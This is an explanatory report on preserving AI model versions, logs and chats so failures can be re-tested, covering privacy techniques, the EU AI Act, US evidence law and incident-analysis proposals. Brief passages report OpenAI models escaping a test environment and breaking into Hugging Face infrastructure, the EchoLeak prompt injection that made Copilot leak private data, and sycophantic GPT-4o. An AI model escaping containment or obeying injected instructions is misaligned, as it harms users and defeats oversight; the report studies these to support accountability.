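Consent helps when the user notices the failure. Anthropic asks people to report bad replies with a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps, and it promised better tools for debugging from this feedback without sacrificing privacy. Relying on users to report failures can't help when the user has died, is ashamed of the conversation, or still believes the bad advice. Under the GDPR, people can also withdraw consent at any time, so a company that needs a record for a lawsuit would do better to rely on the exception for legal claims.

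### Pseudonyms and re-identification

A company can also replace names and account numbers with codes and keep the table matching codes to people in a separate place. The GDPR's term for this is *pseudonymisation*. The regulation encourages it, but the coded data is still personal data for anyone who can obtain the table. Data falls outside the regulation only if nobody can reasonably identify the person from it.

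Chats rarely reach that standard, because people identify themselves in what they write. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with code numbers in place of usernames. New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people who shared her surname.

A few ordinary facts can be enough. Suppose a chat reveals that its author lives in a town with 100,000 adults, has a job that one adult in 500 does, is of an age that one in 50 shares, and has an illness that affects one in 20. If these facts are independent of one another, the expected number of matching people is

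$$100{,}000\times\frac{1}{500}\times\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{20}=0.2$$

Because so few people would match the description by chance, anyone who finds a match has very probably found the author. Long conversations contain many more than four such facts, and chats that are useful for medical re-tests tend to contain the most revealing ones. Codes still protect against casual browsing by staff and make it harder to search an archive for a particular person.

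### Encryption with a separate key holder

The company can protect the text by encrypting each conversation with a separate key, giving the keys to an independent trustee and keeping only the encrypted text. Anyone who steals or buys the archive then can't read it. To re-test a failure, an investigator shows the trustee the user's consent or a court order, and the trustee releases only the key to the relevant conversation. If the user asks for deletion and no hold applies, the trustee destroys the key, which makes every copy of the conversation unreadable, including forgotten backups.

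The trustee would be an obvious target, so it is safer to divide each key among several holders. Adi Shamir published a standard method for this in 1979. To divide the secret number 7 among three holders so that any two can recover it, pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line

$$f(x)=7+3x$$

The three holders could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which meets $x=0$ at 7. A line through a single point could meet $x=0$ at any value, so one holder alone learns nothing. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true. The holders might be the developer, a regulator and a body that represents users. None of them alone could read a chat or block access to it.

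Encryption leaves some privacy risks. The company still sees each conversation while the model is answering it, so users have to trust it not to keep a second copy. A court can order the key holders to cooperate, and a judge who wanted 20 million chats could ask for 20 million keys. The times and sizes of the records can also reveal information. But the arrangement does force anyone who wants to read stored chats to ask more than one institution and to specify which chats.

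### Re-testing inside the company

An investigator may not need to see the conversation. The company can load the archived model on its own machines, run the saved context, for example, 400 times, apply the investigator's rule for what counts as a failure, and report only the number of failures. Reporting that 120 of 400 runs failed reveals almost nothing about the user.

This arrangement requires the investigator to trust the company, and the New York Times case shows how that trust can fail. OpenAI made a similar offer to search its own logs, and the publishers rejected it. They now allege that the company misled them for two years about what it could search. Even if the court rejects that allegation, a result that the other side doesn't believe won't settle a dispute. An outside expert bound to secrecy could watch the runs, and reports from protected hardware could confirm which model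 the machine loaded. Someone also has to judge replies that a simple rule can't classify. Those replies may repeat details from the conversation, so that person should work on the company's premises too.

Privacy is much easier to protect in a re-test than it was in the copyright case. The publishers needed other people's chats because they wanted to know what happened across all of ChatGPT's users. An investigator re-testing one failure needs only one person's conversation, and often that person asked for the investigation.

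### How redaction changes the result

Removing private details from a conversation before a re-test can protect privacy, but it also changes the context. Runs on the redacted text therefore measure a different failure rate from that of the original conversation, and making more runs doesn't correct the difference.

In the pharmacy case, the full input contained a year-old note about blood-pressure tablets, which a redaction tool would probably remove as health information. The model would then have nothing to indicate what the customer's "usual tablets" were and would be more likely to ask. If the dangerous reply appeared in 8 of 400 runs instead of 120, redaction would have cut the failure rate from 30% to 2%. Redaction can also raise the rate, for example by removing the age or symptom that would have made the model cautious. Blanks and black bars are also unusual text, and a model may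 treat a message containing them as a form or a template.

Paraphrasing has the same problem. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can greatly change a failure rate. Someone who paraphrases a distressed message will probably also correct the spelling and calm the tone, which could remove what caused a model such as the sycophantic GPT-4o to fail.

Replacing a detail with a realistic one of the same type usually does less damage than blanking it out. A different surname may make no difference to advice about ibuprofen, although names can suggest sex or ethnicity, and a different town may change which emergency number is correct. The company can test each substitution while it still has the original. It runs both versions $n$ times and computes the difference between the two failure rates, with a 95% interval:

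$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

This simple interval is adequate here because failures are common in both versions. Suppose the original fails in 120 of 400 runs and the version with a new surname in 116. The difference is one percentage point, but the interval runs from about −5 to +7, so 400 runs of each version are too few to rule out a moderate effect. With 4,000 runs of each, the margin shrinks to about two points either way. If the rates still agree, the company can give outsiders the altered conversation and the comparison results. The comparison is possible only while the company still has the original.

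The redactions in the New York Times case caused similar trouble. According to the publishers, even the second version of the sample hid many of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

### When the company fails

All these arrangements depend on the company surviving to honour them. Character.AI, whose service lets people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Its chats were unusually intimate, and some were evidence about a death. The company could also sell them to pay its creditors.

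Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). American bankruptcy law already restricts such sales. If a sale would break the privacy policy under which a company collected personal data, the court must hold a hearing and have an independent ombudsman appointed to advise it on users' privacy.

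In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale still needs court approval. Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, said the service would keep running and user data would move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

Leaving the children's data out of the sale protects them from whatever the buyer might do with it. But those records are the ones most likely to matter in lawsuits over the deaths of minors, and a bankrupt company has little money or reason to look after them. If it deleted them when it closed, the families would lose the evidence. The buyer would be a poor choice to keep them, because it could profit from the chats and may not want to preserve proof that the product it bought was dangerous. If a government agency kept them, the state would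 hold children's private conversations.

A neutral custodian supervised by the court would be better than any of these. The court could have it take encrypted copies of the chats that relate to known claims, pay for storage from the sale proceeds, release a record only to the family concerned or by court order, and destroy the rest on a fixed date. The custodian would also need the weights, the character's instructions and the filters from the time of each conversation, because a buyer that takes over a running service has good reason to replace them. With only the chats, the families could not find out how often the chatbot would have written the same thing.

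## What current law requires to be kept

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States expressly requires a company to keep a withdrawn model for re-testing. The EU's AI Act requires logs and technical documents for certain uses, but those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. American law requires anyone who expects a lawsuit to keep relevant evidence, which could include a model.

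### Logs and documents under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for hiring, scoring exams or assessing credit, and AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. A system's *provider* is the company that puts it on the market under its own name, and its *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example would be both.

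Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as it has stood since July 2026. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For these systems, the log must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

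For other uses, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. For example, a hospital's triage system might satisfy Article 12 by logging the time, a patient number and a risk score. But nobody could re-test the system from that log, because it leaves out the notes the model read.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Each must keep only the logs it controls, and data-protection law can change the period. By the earlier estimate, a log kept for six months is about three times as likely as a 30-day log to survive until someone discovers the harm. The longer period helps a re-test only if the log holds the full context.

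Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years. The documentation describes the system's design, software versions, tests and later changes. An engineer could use it to find out which version was live on a given day, but could not run that version from the documentation alone. The ten years start when the system goes on the market, not when it is withdrawn. If a system fails in its ninth year on the market, the provider may discard the documents at the end of the tenth.

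The Act requires each member state to set rules that keep the documentation available if a provider based there goes bankrupt. Those rules don't cover model weights or logs.

Regulators can ask for logs, documentation and training data, and in some circumstances source code. They can obtain only what the provider still has, and an injured person cannot use these powers. When a high-risk system runs on another company's model, Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the technical access the supplier will give. That contract would be a sensible place to require the supplier to keep every version it serves, but the Act does not require this.

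### Altering a system after an incident

The AI Act comes closest to a preservation rule in Article 73, which covers *serious incidents*. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died. It must report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for some violations that span several countries.

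The provider must then investigate. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

On a narrow reading, the rule covers only changes made as part of an investigation, such as retraining a model to see whether the fault disappears, and not an ordinary patch. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads it more broadly, requiring notice of any change that could harm the later assessment. The draft lists software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved, as well as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. A new system prompt would presumably count as a configuration change.

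Even on the broad reading, the provider has to inform the authorities but need not wait for their permission, so it could notify them and overwrite the model on the same day. Article 73(6) does not require it to keep a copy first, although a regulator who received the notice might ask for one.

In most cases the rule also binds only the provider, so a hospital that bought a triage system and changed its settings after a death would not normally break it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties, presumably including this rule, pass to the deployer.

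The Act also pushes providers to make changes quickly. Article 73(6) itself calls for corrective action, and Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw or disable a system immediately if it breaks the rules. A provider can meet all these duties by storing the faulty version, informing the authorities and then installing the patch. This would delay an urgent fix very little, but the Act leaves it to the provider to decide whether to store the faulty version first.

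### Which dates moved

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, log retention and documents, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
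| The same rules, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports and the limit on alterations (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it does not change the starting date of Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. The text of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date as 2 August 2026.

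Article 73 probably doesn't bind anyone yet, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A 2025 working paper from the Council of the European Union, written while the Omnibus was still a proposal, reasoned that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. It added that duties elsewhere in the Act might already apply, which seems inconsistent, since there would be no high-risk systems for them to apply to.

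Article 111 supports the conclusion that Article 73 has no effect for now. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, which includes every such system in use today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

Under the Omnibus, if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption suits machines better than chatbots. New weights would probably count as a significant change in design, but it is much less clear whether a new system prompt would.

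The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from summer 2026, notes that the final guidance had still not appeared, and there has been no sign of it since. The broad reading of "altering" is therefore only a proposal. Several of the draft's lists, including the one on alterations, end in a bracketed ellipsis.

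### Duties on general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations poses this risk. The leading chatbots run on such models.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office an initial report, then updates every four weeks, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting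 template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

The code also asks for a root cause analysis that covers the outputs involved and the inputs that produced them. This is more useful for a re-test than the high-risk logging rules, since someone has to examine the context and write about it. But a description of a conversation can't replace the original context in a re-test. The code's five-year rule doesn't require the developer to keep the weights. The code also has little legal force of its own. According to the Omnibus, following a code of practice does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

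The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. A developer that deleted a model after the Commission requested access would run a serious risk of a fine, but the article probably does not cover a developer that deleted it a week before the request.

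In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Another obvious question is whether they had kept the model versions involved.

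Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4o is one of these, so it may be withdrawn entirely before the duties apply.

### Whether an ordinary chatbot is covered

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as exam scoring, sorting job applications and deciding on loans, but not general conversation. The classification depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose, so a chatbot marketed for everyday questions does not become high-risk when someone asks it about chest pain. Even if the logging and alteration rules had been in force, they would therefore not have covered any of the chatbot failures described so far.

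The underlying model may still be covered. If a death involved ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to report it under Article 55, because the models behind ChatGPT are large enough to carry systemic risk. A small company's chatbot running on a small open model would probably fall under neither set of rules.

The Omnibus changed who supervises the large chatbots. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It also receives those companies' serious incident reports. One regulator therefore gets the evidence about both a product and its model, which should make it easier to match them.

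The pharmacy chatbot could count as a medical device if the company intends it to give patients individual medical advice. Many such devices will be high-risk from August 2028, but Article 73 limits incident reports about medical devices to violations of fundamental rights, so the customer's bleeding would not have to be reported under it. The EU's separate regulation on medical devices, in force since 2021, would apply instead. It contains almost the same sentence about alterations but also protects samples from the same production batch. Unlike a pacemaker manufacturer, which usually has other units from the batch that failed, a company that overwrites its only copy of a model has no equivalent unless it made a snapshot.

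### The American duty to preserve

In the United States, the duty to keep evidence comes mainly from the courts and applies to every kind of company. It begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 employment case, a federal judge in New York held that a party must then suspend its routine deletion and put a *litigation hold* on relevant documents.

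The duty also covers physical evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver claimed that an airbag had failed to open. He neither kept the crashed car nor warned the company before others repaired it, so General Motors could no longer examine the car as it was after the crash. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case. A family suing over a chatbot has a similar problem when the company has repaired the model, but here the company controlled the evidence.

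Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. A court asks three questions.

1. Should the party have kept the information because it was involved in a lawsuit or expected one?
2. Did it lose the information by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it from another source?

If all three answers are yes, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" when the loss harms the other side's case. It may tell a jury to presume that the missing information was unfavourable, or decide the case outright, only if the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it; carelessness isn't enough.

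No well-known ruling applies this rule to a model's weights, but they are computer files, so they should count as electronic information. A company would struggle to argue that "reasonable steps" don't include keeping a copy, since storage costs so little. The most likely dispute is over whether a lost model can be replaced. A company might say that its current model is an adequate substitute, or that engineers could rebuild the old configuration from their notes. The plaintiffs could answer that tests of a different model don't show how often the original fails, and that nobody can check a rebuilt system against the original without saved outputs.

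A specific court order protects the opposing party more than the general duty to preserve evidence does. If a company deletes a named model version that a judge ordered it to keep, the court can also punish the company for disobedience under Rule 37(b), which does not require proof of intent.

In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris advises companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. It also warns that traditional legal holds miss short-lived and system-generated data. Records of a chatbot reply's routing and settings are data of this kind. A hold that covers the user's account but not the model's release schedule would preserve the conversation while allowing the model to be lost.

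### Model evidence in injury suits

The best-known American orders about chatbot evidence come from the New York Times case and concern conversation logs. They include a May 2025 order to preserve logs, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025), and a March 2026 order to produce more logs, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

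There appears to be no public order requiring OpenAI or Character.AI to keep or hand over a model version or system prompt in the wrongful-death and state lawsuits against them. The plaintiffs may still have asked for these, since lawyers often settle such questions by letter and state trial courts publish few of their rulings on evidence. Some cases also end early. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including one Megan Garcia brought over the death of her 14-year-old son.

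The case of Adam Raine shows why a record of the model version matters. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the chats on his phone and sued OpenAI in August. Between his death and the lawsuit, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, withdrew the update and launched GPT-5. The family had a transcript, but only OpenAI's records could show which version and instructions had produced each reply.

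Lawyers in such a case can already ask for a re-test. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side holds, and California's rules use similar wording. A request could name the weights, system prompt, filters and settings for the date of each conversation, and ask the company to run them under an expert's supervision. The company would probably object that this exposes trade secrets and costs too much. Running the tests on the company's premises would address much of the trade secret objection, and a few hundred runs cost little compared with a lawsuit.

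### State AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require developers to keep weights, system prompts or conversation logs. One person's death after bad advice from a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident, because the law targets catastrophes and models that escape control.

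The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came somewhat closer. It required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep the records for five years after the model left service. Outsiders would still have needed the model to repeat the tests, and the bill did not require anyone to keep it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten act takes effect in January 2027 and also does not require anyone to keep weights, system prompts or conversation logs.

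State rules on particular uses can require longer retention. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring and promotion systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. That could preserve the information a hiring tool used about a job applicant, but it doesn't help someone harmed by a chatbot.

### How far each law reaches

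| Law | Weights | Configuration apart from the system prompt | System prompt | Full context | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | No | Only what the provider logs as a relevant event | Not expressly | Not expressly, except inputs that led to a biometric match | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, documents | A description, not a copy | A description | Not expressly | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
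| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Notice before some changes, but no copy | The same | The same | Notice before changes to logs, under the draft guidance | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| EU code of practice | No | Only as part of the incident record | Only as part of the incident record | A description of the inputs, for five years | Now, for developers that signed |
| US duty to preserve | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit |
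| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | January 2027 |

Only the American duty to preserve can reach all four parts of the system, but it may begin too late.

### A chatbot patched the day after a death

Suppose a user of a general-purpose chatbot dies after weeks of harmful conversations. The next day, the company replaces the model's weights and system prompt and keeps no copy of either.

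In the EU, the high-risk rules would not apply, because this is an ordinary chatbot. If the model carries systemic risk, the company may have to report the death once it learns of it, and under the code of practice it would keep its incident records for five years, but neither duty would recover Monday's version. That version might still be lost if the chatbot were high-risk and all the rules were in force, because the company might not know about the death on Tuesday. It would then have nothing to report and no reason to give notice of the patch.

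In the United States, the outcome depends on what the company knew. If the patch was a routine release and nobody had connected the chatbot with the death, the company had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If the family's lawyer wrote two months later, its duty to preserve evidence would cover only what was left. The saved chat would probably still exist, but the company could have legally deleted the weights, the system prompt and any 30-day operating records by then.

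Now suppose the company's staff read the conversation on Monday night and patched the model because of it. A lawsuit was then easy to foresee, so the company should have stored the old version, though it was still free to install the patch. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies don't delay repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court.

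If the company had overwritten the old version, the family would need to prove intent to obtain the harshest penalties, and the company could plausibly blame haste. A judge could still order milder measures, such as letting the jury hear how the company lost the model and barring the company from presenting clean runs of the patched system as evidence that the failure was rare.

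## Proposals to require preservation

Under current law, a company can often patch a chatbot without keeping the version that failed. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more evidence, and members of Congress have put forward three major AI bills. These proposals cover logs and reports in much more detail than the model itself.

### What to report and what to keep

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan published one of the most detailed plans in August 2025. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, they sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how a company built the agent, including its training data, its system prompt and its *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information that the agent encounters. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in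 noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. (The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.)

Testing for these causes requires evidence that companies may not want to publish, such as users' prompts and the model's written reasoning. The plan therefore separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for more.

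| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or only the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, locations, model identifiers and coded user identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, temperature and random seed | Design and training documents, test results, and a log of what changed in each new version |
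| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | Every action and response, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

Under the plan, developers would store complete logs for a default period and keep them longer if an incident needed more investigation. The plan doesn't specify how many days, but it recommends practices like Anthropic's policy of keeping flagged content longer than ordinary logs. Companies could set a longer period from the start when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account, or reads material about weapons. They could also limit which customers qualify for zero retention.

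The change log would cover training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding, so that investigators could check whether a recent update had introduced the fault. For severe incidents, developers would also give investigators secure access to "the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident". Investigators might work on the developer's premises or through an interface that exposes some of the model's internals. One precedent is the pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American AI safety institutes.

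Developers can't give access to a deleted model, so this last recommendation implies that they must keep the weights, but the plan doesn't say for how long. A developer could store the logs for two years and write a careful change log, yet delete the model that investigators need to run. Any law based on the plan would need to add a retention period for the weights and serving software. It should also require developers to keep more than the seed, which helps investigators repeat one run but not measure how often the failure occurs.

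### EchoLeak

The plan's main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw in 2025, and Microsoft fixed it.

Public information suggests causes in all three groups. The scaffolding didn't catch the malicious instructions or the harmful output, and Copilot had access to an inbox that strangers could send text to. The model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To tell which, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. They would also need documents describing Copilot's defences and the patch.

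If testers also had the old system, they could confirm that their copy of the malicious email works on it before trying it on the patched one. Even then, a test of 400 runs might be too small, because an attacker can keep trying. By the rule of three, 400 runs without a successful attack put the success rate below about 0.75% per email. At 0.75%, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 53% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. To reduce that chance to 1%, the success rate would have to be about 0.01%, and establishing that would take around 30,000 runs without a success.

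EchoLeak also shows that a preservation duty shouldn't depend on proof of harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's incident-reporting rule applies to harm and not to the discovery of a weakness, so it would miss a flaw like EchoLeak unless someone had exploited it.

### Earlier and later research proposals

In 2017, before today's chatbots, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. This record would help investigators work out why a robot had caused an accident, but not how often it would do the same thing again.

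*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to software agents. It considered identifiers that show when an agent is involved, automated monitoring while the agent works, and activity logs for investigating incidents afterwards. More dangerous uses would justify more detailed logs. The logs might also have to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. The paper presents these measures as options for further study, partly because governments or companies could use the logs for surveillance.

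Two reviews from 2026 give more detailed lists. The July guidelines by Sidhu and colleagues call for recording inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration. Companies would also keep a complete, dated history of changes to models, safety filters and tool access, and store their logs so that any tampering is detectable. The review's template for incident reports has fields for the model version and the date when the system returned to normal, but none for whether anyone kept the system as it was before that date.

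Pustozerova and colleagues, writing in September with input from 23 experts, focus on attacks against agents. They would also record who delegated each task, whose permissions the agent was using, and how much autonomy it had, both by design and in practice. An incident can arise from an interaction between components that each work as intended, so investigators may need copies of several models and the code connecting them. The paper leaves open how long before and after an incident the logs need to run. It also leaves open the purpose of reporting, since reproducing an incident and proving something in court may require different evidence.

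### Bills before Congress

None of the three major federal bills is law, and there is no sign that any would require developers to keep withdrawn models for re-testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and describes no such duty, although final texts or later regulations could include one.

Three members of the House announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. They would be well placed to check that a company had stored each version, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Such an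 order ought to require the company to keep a copy, because halting a model doesn't prevent its deletion.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A regulator could make preservation a condition of approval, though approval of a model's first version wouldn't necessarily cover later changes to its prompt or filters.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers protecting weights from theft and responding to critical safety incidents, but the list of required contents doesn't include keeping old versions. The catastrophes it defines involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so one person's death after bad medical advice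 would not qualify.

An earlier House draft would have given licensed auditors access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Audits would have taken place at least twice a year. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was live for only a few days, so a similar model could be released and withdrawn between audits, and the right of access would then help only if the developer still had the system.

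None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add a preservation duty of its own.

### Rules for crashed aircraft and automated cars

Air accident rules protect evidence from the moment of the crash. In the United States, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, cargo, recorders and maintenance records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage to it. If possible, they must first photograph or sketch its original position. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where the crash happened to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs.

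Recordings also need protection. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. In May that year, Congress passed a law phasing in 25-hour recorders. American law also limits access to the recordings, allowing the National Transportation Safety Board to publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio.

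Rules for automated cars are a closer parallel to software. California requires an autonomous car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and sets a three-year period for preserving it. In Germany, highly automated cars store the time and place of each handover between the driver and the system. The retention period is normally six months but extends to three years if the car was in an accident, much like the extendable period in the 2025 plan for AI agents. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires that investigators be able to identify which software version was running at each recorded event. They can then request the right version, but they still need a working copy to re-test it.

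### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Investigators have to take wreckage away and guard it because it is unique, but a company can copy a model's weights exactly, at little cost, and give investigators the copy while the original stays in use.

A company can preserve a faulty chatbot by copying it before installing a patch. Unlike a crashed aircraft, a chatbot that gave one person dangerous advice may still be operating and answering millions of others. If the law treated it like wreckage and banned all changes until investigators arrived, the company would have to leave a dangerous system running or shut down the whole service. Copying is closest to the aviation rule about photographing wreckage before moving it, but a complete software copy preserves far more than a photograph.

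Plane crashes are usually obvious at once, but a chatbot's advice may take months to cause noticeable harm. If a duty to preserve evidence began only when an accident was reported, as in aviation, the company would often have replaced the model by then. Developers would therefore have to save every version routinely, before they knew which ones would need re-testing.

In one respect, AI needs preservation more than aviation does. After a crash, investigators can usually examine other aircraft of the same type, but an update can leave no copy of the old model running. AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB to take custody of an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence stays with the company under investigation.

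### The argument for a duty

The case for a legal duty rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can measure a failure rate without the system that failed and the input it received.
2. Routine updates and deletions destroy that evidence.
3. The companies that hold the evidence may benefit from losing it.
4. Preserving it is affordable.
5. Companies can contain the risks to privacy and security.

If these premises are true, the law should require companies to preserve the evidence, at least for serious failures. The argument also depends on whether knowing the failure rate is worth the effort, which is easier to accept after a death than after a minor error.

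### Whether investigators need the original

A possible objection to requiring preservation is that investigators don't need to know how often the original system failed, even if only that system can be used to measure it. Engineers can often find a fault by reading code. In the EchoLeak case, for example, a strong clue was that Copilot mixed strangers' emails with private files. A regulator could also order a company to fix its current system without knowing how often the old one failed.

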